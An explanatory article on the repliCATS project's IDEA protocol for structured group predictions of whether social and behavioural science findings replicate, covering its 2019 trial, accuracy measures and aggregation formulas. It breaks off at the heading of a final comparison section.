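# The repliCATS project and the IDEA protocol: group predictions of whether research findings replicate

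## Where repliCATS came from and how a group judges a claim

repliCATS (Collaborative Assessments for Trustworthy Science) is a research project at the University of Melbourne in which small groups of people predict whether published findings from the social and behavioural sciences would hold up if someone repeated the study. Fiona Fidler leads it. Between 2019 and 2022 its groups judged about 3,900 findings for SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, DARPA. They worked by a fixed procedure, the IDEA protocol, whose letters stand for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. People judge privately, talk, and judge privately again, and the research team then combines the second set of judgments by formula.

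### Why predict a replication instead of running it

A replication tests an old finding on new data. Large replication projects in psychology, economics and neighbouring fields have found that many published results do not replicate. In *Eliciting group judgements about replicability*, Pearson, Fraser and colleagues put the share that replicates at around 50% or less. More replications would help to separate reliable findings from unreliable ones, but researchers run very few. Pearson and colleagues cite an estimate that attempted replications make up only 1% of published studies in psychology.

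The reasons for predicting whether a finding will replicate are mostly practical. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) point out in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* that a replication takes money and labour and does little for the career of the person who runs it. Some studies are impossible to repeat because they rest on a national census or on past historical circumstances. A reasonably accurate forecast would cost far less than a replication. It could give policy-makers some idea of which findings to rely on and help funders choose the replications most worth paying for.

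DARPA wanted a large number of such forecasts. Its goal for SCORE was a set of automated tools that would give claims across the social and behavioural literature a confidence score, meaning a single probability of replication. A "claim" here is one finding taken from a paper, stated with the statistical test that supports it. It is often a single entry in one of the paper's tables, and the paper's overall thesis may be much broader.

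*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) describes how several teams divided the work. The Center, a nonprofit that promotes openness in research, sampled claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields including criminology, economics, psychology and sociology. It also coordinated replications of some of the claims. Two teams, repliCATS and Replication Markets, collected human predictions. Replication Markets ran prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a claim replicates, so the price serves as a forecast. Three other teams built automated methods, and DARPA could use the repliCATS scores as a benchmark for them.

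In Phase 1, from February 2019 to November 2020, repliCATS groups judged 3,000 claims. In Phase 2, which ran until May 2022, they judged 900 more and also assessed 200 whole papers.

### From the Delphi method to IDEA

Much of the team came from ecology and biosecurity, where officials often have to make decisions before data exist and so ask experts for numerical estimates. Anca Hanea, Bonnie Wintle and Mark Burgman had spent years at Melbourne studying how to improve those estimates. Hannah Fraser led the published account of the repliCATS process, and Wintle led the report on a 2019 trial with claims whose replication results already existed. Hanea led the work on formulas for combining estimates, and Fallon Mody led the final comparison of predictions with outcomes.

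Their starting point was the Delphi method. In a classic Delphi exercise, a facilitator sends experts a questionnaire, circulates the anonymous answers, and repeats the process for several rounds. The original aim was agreement. The experts never speak to one another directly. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues object that experts' answers may converge over the rounds without becoming more accurate, and that people who cannot talk have trouble finding out that they have read the question differently. Open discussion aimed at consensus has other problems, including overconfidence and groupthink. IDEA is a compromise in which experts make a private estimate (Round 1), discuss the question, and then make a second private estimate (Round 2), without having to agree.

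The team refined the protocol in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2011. Over four years, 150 people used it on a total of 155 questions about world events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) found that the protocol performed well against a simple average of forecasts and a prediction market, although some of the results were not statistically significant.

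Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) give a better idea of the size of the effect in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a later study on the Great Barrier Reef. They recruited 76 people with varying knowledge of the reef, assigned them at random to eight groups, and asked them to forecast quantities such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef. Fifty-eight stayed for Round 2. Of the 44 who then changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate and eight less so. The gain for whole groups was smaller, as only six of the eight improved, and those only slightly.

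Two other findings from the reef study are relevant to how repliCATS later recruited. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would be accurate, which supports recruiting widely. An average over all 58 people did no better than the typical group of five to nine, which suggests that small groups are enough. But the study had no control group, and Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that people may have improved only because they looked at their answers a second time, rather than because of the discussion.

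### One claim, four steps

Pearson and colleagues give the example of a SCORE claim that a hard-to-read font led people to solve more moderately difficult syllogisms (short logic problems) correctly than a clear font did. The supporting test compares the accuracy rates with the two fonts.

A participant who opens this claim on the project's website sees a short description of the claim and the test, a link to the full paper and, where available, the sample size, effect size and p-value. In this step, called Investigate, the participant reads alone. Participants start alone because people who hear a confident colleague first tend to anchor on what the colleague said, and the group then loses the ideas they would have had by themselves.

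Before predicting whether a finding will replicate, repliCATS participants answer two other questions. In the 2024 participant guide, these are roughly how well the reader understands the paper and whether the underlying effect seems plausible at first reaction. (By then the project was asking about whole papers on eight dimensions. The Phase 1 form was shorter, with two questions before the replication question and one after it.) The first two questions give people a separate place to record opinions that could distort the prediction. Readers may mark a study down because it is badly written or because they find the idea silly, and neither is a sure sign that it will fail to replicate. Someone who doubts that an ugly font can improve logical reasoning can record that doubt under plausibility, then consider the evidence separately. Bad design is not a sure sign of failure either. Fraser and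 colleagues give the example of a study whose outcome measure is not independent of the supposed cause, so anyone who repeats it exactly will get the same result, even if the result means little.

Participants then estimate the probability that a close replication by independent researchers would give a result consistent with the original. A close replication follows the original methods except in details that should not matter. It succeeds if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. "Significant" here means that a result so strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. When new data can't be collected, as with some economic or historical claims, participants imagine a test on a different existing dataset.

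The 2024 guide adds that participants should imagine 100 replications, each at least as large as the original study and each with a 90% chance of detecting an effect somewhat smaller than the published one, all pooled into a single result. This keeps them from lowering their estimate merely because a replication might be small or careless. But the real test is often a single replication, which can miss a true effect by chance, and a participant who follows the instruction exactly will not account for that risk.

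Each participant gives a three-point estimate. They first think of all the reasons the claim might fail and give a lowest probability, then think of the reasons it might succeed and give a highest. Only then do they weigh the two and give a best estimate. For the font claim, someone might enter 20%, 65% and 40%. This order should counter confirmation bias, since everyone has to argue both sides. It should also reduce overconfidence and keep people from fixing on one number and building a narrow range around it.

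How well it does so is open to doubt. The format is based on *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010), which examined how many steps to use when asking experts for a range. Hemming and colleagues report that the version that reduced overconfidence has four steps, including one in which the expert states how likely the range is to contain the true value. repliCATS leaves out that step. Nobody could check the answer anyway, because the outcome of a replication is a yes or a no, which cannot fall within a range such as 20% to 65%.

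Experts remain quite overconfident even with the four-step version. In *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues used it with Australian defence experts and converted their answers to ranges that should have contained the true answer 90% of the time. The average expert's ranges did so 36% of the time. Pooling nine experts with equal weight raised the figure to 93%, which suggests that pooling helped more than the question format.

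Fraser and colleagues cite counter-evidence on the order of the questions. In three online experiments, members of the public answered general-knowledge and estimation questions in a four-step format, some giving their best estimate before the bounds and others after. The order made no significant difference to the accuracy of the best estimate in two experiments, and in the third it mattered for only one of three question types. Across all three, giving the bounds first had a small advantage but did not make the ranges better calibrated. None of the experiments involved researchers or replications, so they don't settle the question for repliCATS. They do raise doubts about the project's participant guide, which still said in 2024 that there was "good evidence" for putting the bounds first. The bounds also record how unsure each person was, and some of the project's formulas use that information.

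The Discuss step begins once participants have submitted their Round 1 answers. They can then see everyone else's answers and written reasons, along with a simple average of the group's estimates. Participants appear under avatars such as Koala11 instead of their names, so that a professor's opinion carries no more weight on the screen than a student's. In a workshop the group then talks, which leaves participants at best partly anonymous. A facilitator steers the conversation towards the questions where estimates differ most and asks for the reasons behind the extreme ones. The facilitator also asks people who gave very narrow ranges whether they know something the others do not. One member might remember a failed attempt to reproduce the font effect, and another might notice that the sample was tiny. People often discover that they have understood the claim differently. The facilitator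 encourages counterarguments to guard against groupthink and does not try to bring the group to agreement.

In the Estimate step, everyone answers again privately, whether or not they have changed their minds. Privacy matters most here because a junior researcher who kept quiet while a senior colleague talked can still enter 25%. Showing people the group average just before they answer can encourage herding, but Hemming and colleagues saw little of it in the reef study, where participants revised a median of three of their 13 best estimates.

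In the last step, Aggregate, the research team computes the confidence score from the Round 2 estimates, with no further input from participants. If four people finish at 35%, 40%, 45% and 60%, the plain average is 45%. The team also devised many more complex formulas, some of which give more weight to people who show signs of being good forecasters. With any of these methods, the group doesn't have to negotiate a number, which is when the loudest or most stubborn member would have the most influence.

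### The platform and its volunteers

All this could be done with pen and paper, but to handle thousands of claims the team built a website, adapting the code of SWARM, an earlier Melbourne system for group reasoning. The site holds the claims, records consent, offers a glossary and short training materials, and awards participants badges for useful habits such as writing down their reasons.

Groups assessed claims either in workshops or remotely. In workshops, fixed groups with a facilitator worked through a list of claims, usually face to face, and took just under 30 minutes per claim on average. Participants in three large workshops, held alongside research conferences in the Netherlands, in Melbourne and online, assessed about a third of the Phase 1 claims. In remote mode, volunteers picked claims that interested them and worked whenever they liked, without a facilitator. Those who chose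 the same claim became its group.

Remote mode made the volume possible but somewhat weakened the discussion. The first person to reach a claim had nobody else's reasoning to read before entering a Round 2 answer, and the second had only one other person's. The team therefore added a 72-hour window for revision. Once enough people had answered, the platform closed the claim to newcomers and emailed the group, inviting them to read each other's comments and revise their answers.

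Groups at first needed at least five people. After groups had assessed 150 claims remotely, the team reduced the minimum to four on what Pearson and colleagues call "purely pragmatic grounds". The team then checked how much people changed their answers between rounds, and concluded that four was workable but fewer was not desirable. No accuracy data existed yet, so the check could show only that people in groups of four still responded to one another, not that their predictions were as good as those from groups of five.

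Phase 1 drew 759 registered users, of whom 550 judged at least one claim. Both counts are slightly imprecise because some people used more than one identity. Most were unpaid or received only a token amount. Four judgments on each of 3,000 claims make at least 12,000 judgments. Split equally, that would be about 22 per active user, or about eleven hours of work each at workshop pace.

That is a lot to ask of volunteers, as Fraser and colleagues acknowledge. People contribute less, and less carefully, the longer a task goes on. Reading the paper and gathering information already took about a third of the time, so there was little to trim. Participants in distant time zones could not talk and instead exchanged comments over days, which weakened the discussion, the step that most distinguishes IDEA from a survey.

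Groups were also less diverse than the protocol calls for, because the team could not fully control who joined and people who choose their own claims tend to choose from their own field. It is unclear whether this harmed the predictions, because knowledge of the field helps too, and nobody has worked out the best balance between expertise and diversity.

For SCORE, the team could recruit only enough people to have one group judge each claim, which is the most important limitation when interpreting the results. In the 2019 trial, five groups judged every claim, so the team could see how much the groups differed. Each SCORE confidence score comes from a single group of perhaps four or five people, and there is no way to tell how different it would have been with another group.

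### How to score a prediction

Researchers commonly use three measures of accuracy, which can give conflicting results. Suppose a group gives four claims an 80%, 70%, 60% and 20% chance of replicating, and only the first two replicate.

Classification accuracy is the share of predictions on the correct side of 50%, excluding any at exactly 50%. The group was wrong only about the claim at 60%, so it scores three out of four, or 75%. The measure is simple but crude, because a prediction of 51% counts the same as one of 99%.

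AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a claim that replicated was rated above one that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the example, the group rated both claims that replicated above both that did not, so the AUC is 1, even though the group gave 60% to a claim that failed. Had it given that claim 75%, it would have ranked three of the four possible pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. AUC depends only on the order of the claims, not on whether the probabilities are too high or too low.

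The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Here the gaps are 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, and the average of their squares is about 0.13. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

These numbers mean little without the base rate, the share of tested claims that replicated, which is 50% in the example. If 80% of claims had replicated, a person who knew nothing about any particular claim could answer "80%" to everything and reach a classification accuracy of 80% and a Brier score of 0.16. Only the AUC, at 0.5, would show that the person's answers did not separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Accuracy figures are therefore not directly comparable between sets of claims with different base rates. According to the Center for Open Science, 49% of the 164 papers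 that teams tried to replicate in SCORE replicated successfully, so predicting failure for every paper would have been right 51% of the time.

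## The 2019 trial on claims already replicated, and the reasons people gave

The repliCATS team first measured its groups' accuracy in July 2019, at a two-day workshop in Rotterdam before the annual conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS). SCORE had no replication results yet, so the team used known-outcome claims, which other researchers had already tried to replicate. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports how accurate the predictions were and what reasons people gave for them.

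### The judges and the claims

The team randomly picked 25 of the 156 people at the workshop for the trial and put them in five groups of five. Every group judged the same 25 claims. For each claim, participants read privately for about 15 minutes and discussed it for another 15. Most were graduate students or early-career researchers, and 21 worked in psychology. They probably knew more about replication than most psychologists do, since 18 had experience with replication studies and 18 had preregistered a study (recorded their design and analysis plan in advance).

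The team drew the claims from a database of 341 that the Center for Open Science had compiled from large replication projects. They kept only claims whose replication had at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters as large as the original, which made it less likely that a replication had missed a real effect by chance. They chose 25 claims because a person's Brier score is unstable with fewer than about 20 predictions.

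The outcomes of the old replications were public, so participants could already have known them. The team removed ten claims that had attracted media attention. Facilitators, who did not know the outcomes, also asked anyone who was confident of knowing a result to stay out of the discussion of that claim. This helped keep the result from the rest of the group, but the person who knew it still entered estimates, and the analysis included them. Three coders later read the 1,889 written comments, and at least one of them saw signs of prior knowledge in 22. More judgments may have been affected, since comments were optional and someone who half-remembered a result might not have mentioned it.

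### 84% accuracy, and what to compare it with

Averaged over all 25 people, the best estimates were on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims, a classification accuracy of 84%. Fraser and colleagues report an AUC of 0.94 for the pooled judgments, which is close to a perfect ranking. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, report a base rate of 0.52, meaning 13 of the 25 claims replicated, so the base rate explains little of this performance.

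The average participant was right about 75% of the claims, according to Hanea and colleagues, so pooling 25 people raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, to 84%. The single groups that judged claims for SCORE would probably have scored below 84% even on these claims. The trial also used only 25 claims, and a standard 95% confidence interval for 21 correct out of 25 runs from about 65% to 94%.

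Fraser and colleagues compare the 84% with a range of 61% to 86% for earlier surveys and prediction markets. Wintle and colleagues include one more project, in which the survey did slightly worse than that range. The classification accuracies they list are:

| Claims predicted | Prediction market | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology studies (2015) | 71% | 58% |
| 18 laboratory experiments in economics (2016) | 61% | 61% |
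| 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 86% | 86% |
| Psychology studies from the Many Labs 2 project (2019) | 75% | 67% |

Only the forecasts for the *Nature* and *Science* studies were more accurate than those in the trial. In the economics project, forecasters were right about 61% of the experiments, but 61% of the experiments replicated, so they did no better than someone who predicted success every time. Outside the social sciences, forecasts have sometimes been much worse. In preclinical cancer research, experts predicted success in 73% of their forecasts for five replications, and none of the five succeeded.

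The comparison cannot show that the IDEA protocol works better than a survey or a market, because each project used a different set of claims. The trial drew on some of the same replication projects but took only claims with high-powered replications, and Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the good result. A fair test would have similar people use each method to predict whether the same claims replicate. Fraser and colleagues say they could not do this without repeating the whole experiment and doubling the burden on participants.

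Fraser and colleagues also advise caution about the 84%. Most of the papers were from psychology and most of the judges were psychology researchers, who may have spotted signs of trouble that they would miss in another field. The team also expected some participants to know some of the outcomes already. They conclude that the trial justifies using the process but that measuring its accuracy precisely needs further work.

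Newer evidence makes forecasts of replication look less reliable. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes. The correlation for survey answers was 0.26, with a margin of error that includes zero. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports that the repliCATS groups' accuracy fell to 68% on 37 new replications.

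### Did discussion help?

Wintle registered four hypotheses in August 2019, after the workshop but before seeing any of the data. The first was that people would be more accurate after discussion, and the data supported it. The average Brier score fell by 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.04). In Round 1, individual scores ranged from 0.127 to 0.251, so the least accurate participant did about as well as someone who answers 50% every time.

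Each round produced 625 best estimates. Between rounds, 254 of them improved by an average of 13 percentage points, 121 got worse by an average of 11, and 250 did not change. The average gain across all 625 was about three points. Twenty of the 25 participants became more accurate overall.

The written comments give some idea of how this happened. One person lowered their estimate from 75% to 40% after hearing evidence against the study's premise and learning that the original researchers had run multiple tests on an existing dataset. Another went from 70% to 50% after realising that the sample size did not match the reported statistics. According to Wintle and colleagues, discussion most often helped by correcting or clarifying people's understanding of the claim.

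Like the reef study, the trial had no control group. But the comments suggest that discussion produced at least part of the gain, because people credited colleagues with pointing out specific facts they had missed.

### Can one tell in advance who will be accurate?

If the team could identify good judges beforehand, it could recruit them or give their estimates more weight. The other three hypotheses were each about possible signs of a good judge, and the evidence for them is mixed.

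The second hypothesis was that people who scored higher on a 22-question quiz would predict better. The quiz covered statistics and research about research, such as how often published findings replicate. Wintle and colleagues expected the link to be clearest in Round 1, before people had learned from one another, but it was weak and not statistically significant in that round. It was significant in Round 2, though each additional correct answer went with a Brier score only about 0.006 lower. The statistics questions accounted for most of the link. Wintle and colleagues suggest that statistical knowledge helps with any claim, whereas knowing the typical replication rate gives a sensible starting point but does less to separate good judges from bad ones.

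The third hypothesis, that people who rated their own expertise and understanding lower would change their answers more, was only partly supported. For each extra point of self-rated expertise on a seven-point scale, people shifted their estimates by about one percentage point less on average. Expertise had no clear link with changes to the bounds, and understanding had no consistent link with changes to either the estimates or the bounds. However, almost everyone said they understood the claims well, so there was little variation to study.

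The fourth hypothesis was that people would judge a claim more accurately when they reported more expertise on it, understood it better or gave a narrower interval between their lower and upper bounds. Understanding again made no difference, and expertise had a small effect that just missed statistical significance. Interval width had a clearer effect. In Round 1, an interval ten percentage points wider went with a best estimate about 2.4 points further from the truth.

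When Wintle and colleagues averaged over all the claims a person had assessed, neither interval width nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. A narrow interval is therefore some evidence that a particular judgment is accurate, but not a reliable sign that the person is a better judge. Part of the link between narrow intervals and accuracy may be arithmetic, since someone whose best estimate is 95% has little room above it and will tend to give a narrower interval than someone at 50%.

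Wintle and colleagues also looked for other signs of accuracy, without firm predictions. Education, career stage and number of publications had no detectable link with accuracy. People who had preregistered a study were more accurate in Round 1, and accuracy correlated moderately with numeracy and with the number of statistics courses taken. People who changed their estimates most between rounds had the best scores in Round 2. With only 25 people and so many comparisons, some of these links could easily be due to chance. Wintle and colleagues suggest that the link with preregistration may disappear as the practice becomes common.

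### From written comments to a score

Participants could explain their answers in three text boxes in each round. They filled in about half of the 3,750 boxes available across all claims. For the main question, whether the claim would replicate, they wrote a reason 84% of the time in Round 1 and less often in Round 2. The comments were short, averaging 26 words on that question. Participants gave much of their reasoning aloud and did not write it down.

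To analyse the comments, the team used a codebook of 24 categories, such as effect size, sample size, plausibility and the reputation of a journal or field. Three analysts independently marked which categories applied to each piece of text. After training on sample data, they coded everything once, discussed their differences, and coded everything again at least two weeks later. The team used only the second round of coding.

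They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A code passed if alpha was at least 0.66 across all three analysts, or if it was at least 0.50 across all three and at least 0.75 between two of them. The data guide in repliCATS's *aggreCAT datasets* lists 11 codes that passed. Those that failed include "questionable research practices", which covers habits such as trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. Readers can easily disagree about whether a comment hints at these habits.

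A participant's breadth of reasoning on a claim is the number of different codes, out of the 11 that passed, that appear anywhere in what the person wrote about it. For example, one participant distrusted a study of priming, in which a subtle cue is supposed to influence people's behaviour. The participant called the priming literature "particularly suspect", noted a small sample and suspected that the result was noise or the product of selective analysis. The analysts gave this comment four codes, but only two of them, reputation and sample size, are among the 11, so it adds two to the count. Repeating a reason does not raise the count. Analysts did not judge whether a reason was good, or whether it was for or against the claim.

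### What accurate participants wrote

People who gave a wider range of reasons tended to predict slightly better. Breadth of reasoning accounted for about 17% of the differences between participants' Brier scores in Round 1 and 15% in Round 2, and only the Round 1 result was statistically significant. Wintle and colleagues did not preregister this analysis and describe it as exploratory. Breadth also depends partly on how much a person likes to write, and some accurate participants explained very little. The team still went on to use breadth as one way of weighting people's estimates.

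More accurate participants mentioned effect size and reputation more often than others. They were also more likely to say that a claim was outside their area of expertise, perhaps because people who notice the limits of their knowledge make more careful estimates. These results are also exploratory. With 24 codes to test, about one would appear linked with accuracy by chance.

If the link with effect size is real, better judges tended to think about the size of the effect. The link doesn't show what they concluded from it, so it doesn't provide a simple rule such as "trust large effects". One participant was "mostly swayed by how strong the effect is", while another distrusted a "HUGE effect size that seems unrealistic", and analysts gave both comments the same code. According to *R/data.R*, which documents the trial's data, analysts were supposed to apply this code generously, to any remark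 suggesting that the person had considered the size of the effect.

The trial's comments are a small part of what the project collected. In Phase 1 of SCORE, participants wrote 46,408 justifications for their judgments of 3,000 claims. Fraser and colleagues report that five analysts coded 13,901 of these (about 30%), covering 776 claims, with at least two analysts reading each one. The project has since released participants' comments in a dataset described in *repliCATS-SCORE*, so other researchers can continue the coding.

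### Reviewing papers, students and preprints

Readers can learn what might be wrong with a study from the reasons people gave for their predictions, but not from a probability such as 40%. In a session described by ReproducibiliTea (2020), a journal club in Oxford, members considered a claim about how courts behave. They found the claim intuitive and were happy with the statistical test. Their only doubt was that courts might change their behaviour, perhaps in response to the study itself, so that a later replication would find something different. Someone using the finding would learn from this that its age matters more than its statistics. Fraser and colleagues suggest that researchers could also use such comments to decide what to study next, such as a measurement that several readers distrust.

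In Phase 2 the project applied this kind of assessment to 200 whole papers as well as to single claims. Groups of four to six people, each with a facilitator, evaluated two or three papers at a workshop, and repliCATS added questions about validity and generalisability. In the later version of the questions in the 2024 repliCATS participant guide, participants answer questions about comprehension, plausibility and replicability. They also judge whether the paper gives enough information for others to repeat the work, whether other analysts with the same data would reach the same result, whether the finding would extend to other people, places and measures, and whether the design, statistics and conclusions are sound. The last question is about overall credibility, which repliCATS deliberately leaves undefined. Participants put all their reasons in a single text box.

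Some evidence supports asking these questions separately. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, another study from SCORE, compared whether findings held up when someone repeated the original analysis, analysed the same data differently or collected new data. The correlations between these three outcomes were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, although how the researchers selected claims probably distorted one of these figures. A paper that does well on one test may therefore do badly on another, which a prediction of replicability alone would miss.

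The team also uses the procedure for teaching. Students at the University of North Carolina did it for extra credit, and *Using 'repliCATS in the Classroom' to foster students' critical thinking*, a 2025 SIPS conference abstract, describes two rounds of an exercise with about 3,800 first-year students at Melbourne. Participants in the main project, especially those early in their careers, told the team that they had become better at evaluating research by seeing how others did it. Fraser and colleagues take this as a sign that the process could train peer reviewers, who usually learn by imitation. This feedback shows that participants found the experience useful, but not that they write better reviews afterwards.

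The project has since moved closer to peer review by assessing preprints, papers that researchers post online before a journal has reviewed them. The guide in repliCATS's *Resources — SMART preprints*, from August 2024, has seven questions about a single claim. It asks participants to write in full sentences and in a tone suitable for the paper's author, because the comments will eventually be public. The process always ends after Round 2, which avoids what Fraser and colleagues call "consensus by fatigue" among reviewers who must agree on a verdict. Publishing the comments should make them more useful to authors, but it may also make people less frank about the reputation of a field or a laboratory, one of the reasons accurate participants in the trial mentioned more often.

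## How several estimates become one score

The members of a repliCATS group may still disagree after Round 2, and the repliCATS team must combine their answers into one confidence score. The team has devised dozens of formulas for this, and when a group is divided, the choice of formula can determine whether the group's prediction is that the finding will replicate or that it won't.

### Why the team used formulas

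A group could instead keep talking until everyone accepts one number. Wilkinson and Gould (2026) argue in *Introducing {aggreCAT}*, a guide to the team's software, that this is difficult and slow, and makes little sense when several views are valid. It would have been especially hard in SCORE's remote groups. Using a formula also keeps each person's answer on record, so the team can later recalculate every score in a different way.

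The best-supported formulas give more weight to people who did well on "seed questions", to which the researchers already know the answers. But Hanea and colleagues point out that the evidence for these formulas comes from estimates of quantities. Measures of a person's accuracy are much less stable for probabilities of yes-or-no events, so a reliable measure would require many more seed questions, too many to ask of volunteers. The team instead looked for proxies, which are measures that might correlate with accuracy and don't require knowing any outcomes.

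### Five answers and six scores

Suppose five people finish Round 2 with best estimates of 25% (interval 5% to 65%), 55% (40% to 70%), 60% (50% to 70%), 65% (55% to 75%) and 35% (10% to 70%). The table applies six formulas to these answers. The software's manual, *Mathematically Aggregating Expert Judgments* (Wilkinson, Gould and colleagues, 2025), gives the exact definitions. B is a person's best estimate, L is the lower bound, U is the upper bound and n is the number of people.

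| Method | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (B₁ + … + Bₙ) / n | 48% |
| Median | the middle value of B | 55% |
| Log-odds mean | the mean of ln(B / (1 − B)), converted back to a probability | 47.5% |
| Beta-transformed mean | H(mean), where H is the cumulative beta distribution with both parameters at 7 | 44% |
| Mean of distributions | the value at which the average of everyone's cumulative distribution reaches 0.5 | 55.6% |
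| Interval-weighted mean | the sum of w × B divided by the sum of w, where w = 1 / (U − L) | 54.5% |

Three of the formulas predict failure and three predict success. The two doubters, at 25% and 35%, gave intervals 60 points wide, while the two most confident believers gave intervals 20 points wide. The plain mean counts everyone equally, so the doubters pull it below 50%. Weighting narrower intervals more heavily gives each doubter a third of the weight of each of those two believers, which raises the score above 50%.

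### Plain and transformed averages

The mean is the usual benchmark, but one extreme answer can move it a lot, and averages tend towards 50%, where they are not very informative. The median solves the first problem by ignoring how extreme the outliers are, but this helps only if the outliers are wrong. Hanea and colleagues suggest that under the IDEA protocol the outliers may well be right, because someone who has heard the group's arguments and still disagrees may have a good reason.

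The log-odds mean averages the logarithms of the odds that each person's estimate implies. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. On this logarithmic scale, going from 98% to 99% is about as big a step as going from 50% to 67%, so people who are nearly certain have more influence than in a plain mean. Log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100%, so analysts first move such answers slightly towards 50%.

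The beta-transformed mean counteracts the drift towards 50%. If several people hold different pieces of evidence and each arrives at 70%, their combined evidence may justify a figure well above 70%. The formula therefore moves the plain mean away from 50%. With both parameters at 7, a mean of 60% becomes 77%, a mean of 70% becomes 94%, and a mean of 50% does not change.

### Averaging whole distributions

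This method uses all three numbers each person gives. It treats the lower bound as the person's 5th percentile, the best estimate as the median and the upper bound as the 95th percentile, and spreads the probability evenly between these points. For the first person in the example, 5% of the probability lies below 5%, 45% between 5% and 25%, 45% between 25% and 65%, and 5% above 65%. The software averages the five cumulative curves and takes the median of the averaged curve.

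However, repliCATS never told participants that their bounds should be the 5th and 95th percentiles. Participants probably interpreted the bounds differently from one another, and the same person may have interpreted them differently from claim to claim. Hanea and colleagues call the percentile assumption "quite a strong and arguably arbitrary" one, and think it may explain why the method gave mediocre results on every dataset.

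### Weights and the proxies behind them

Most of the team's formulas are weighted means like the last row of the table, and they differ only in the weight.

**Interval width.** A narrow interval may show that a person knows something. The team's simplest version is the one in the table. A second version divides the widest interval that the person gave on any claim by the current one, giving a weight of (widest interval) / (U − L). The idea is that some people always give narrow intervals, and confidence is more informative when it is unusual for that person. Suppose the two people with 20-point intervals never give wider ones, and the widest interval for each of the other three is 60 points. The weights are then 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the score falls to 49.2%, which is again a prediction of failure. Under this formula, someone who has judged only one claim always gets a weight of 1, the lowest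 possible, however narrow the interval.

The **change of mind** method weights each person's estimate by the change in their best estimate between rounds plus the average change in their two bounds. It is based on earlier studies in which people who revised their answers often became more accurate. But anyone who changes nothing gets a weight of zero, and in the 2019 trial many best estimates stayed the same. The method also conflicts with the argument that people who keep their answers after discussion may have good reasons for doing so.

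**Breadth of reasoning.** The weight on each person's estimate is the number of distinct kinds of reason in their comments on the claim. A second version counts a reason less if the person uses it on nearly every claim. If nobody in the group gave a reason that the analysts could code, the software uses the log-odds mean.

**Quiz score weighting** gives more weight to the estimates of people who did better on the optional quiz about statistics and replication. The link between quiz scores and accuracy was weak in the trial, and a later SCORE study, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), did not find it. The correlation between total quiz score and classification accuracy after discussion was −0.01 among about 170 participants.

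Other formulas give more weight to people who write longer comments, say they understand the claim well, or give answers that are not multiples of five, such as 63%. The team's "KitchSinkWAgg" formula multiplies together three weights, which favor narrow intervals, lopsided intervals, and intervals that vary a lot from claim to claim.

Weighting can badly distort a small group's result by giving one or two people too much influence. In *aggreCAT*, Gould, Gray and colleagues apply some of the formulas to five experts' estimates of how many green turtles a gillnet ban would save per month in winter. The final best estimates ranged from about 7 to 350, with a mean of 142. Weighting by interval width gives 15, because one expert answered 6.67 with an interval about one turtle wide and so received 81% of the total weight. Weighting by change of mind gives 329, because only two experts had revised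 their answers and both expected hundreds of turtles. Probabilities cannot differ by so much, so a confidence score would be distorted less, but one overconfident person in a group of four could still largely determine it.

### Bayesian methods

A Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution for an unknown quantity, called the prior, and revises it in the light of data. Here the data are the participants' answers. The team's basic version assumes that each person's log-odds vary around an underlying value μ for the claim:

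ln(B / (1 − B)) ~ Normal(μ, σ), where σ = (U − L + 0.01) × √(σ²ₚ + σ²꜀)

The two terms under the root describe how much the person's estimates vary and how much estimates of the claim vary. The prior for μ is centred on 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. According to the manual, the software takes the median of the revised distribution for μ and converts it back to a probability. A normal model weights each answer by 1/σ², and σ grows with the width of the interval, so halving an answer's interval gives that answer roughly four times the weight.

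The model estimates these variations from several claims at once, so a claim's score depends on which other claims are in the calculation. Gould and colleagues scored the same five answers twice and got 0.70 when the calculation included three other claims and 0.74 when it included only one.

The second Bayesian method, BayPRIORsAgg, takes its prior from a separate statistical model that predicts replication from attributes of the original study. If that model gave a study a 30% chance because of its small sample, for instance, the calculation would start from 30% and the participants' answers would then move it. In the trial, the two Bayesian methods scored equally on every measure, which suggests that the prior made little difference. But the trial had 25 answers for each claim, and a prior should matter more in a group of four or five.

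### How the methods compared

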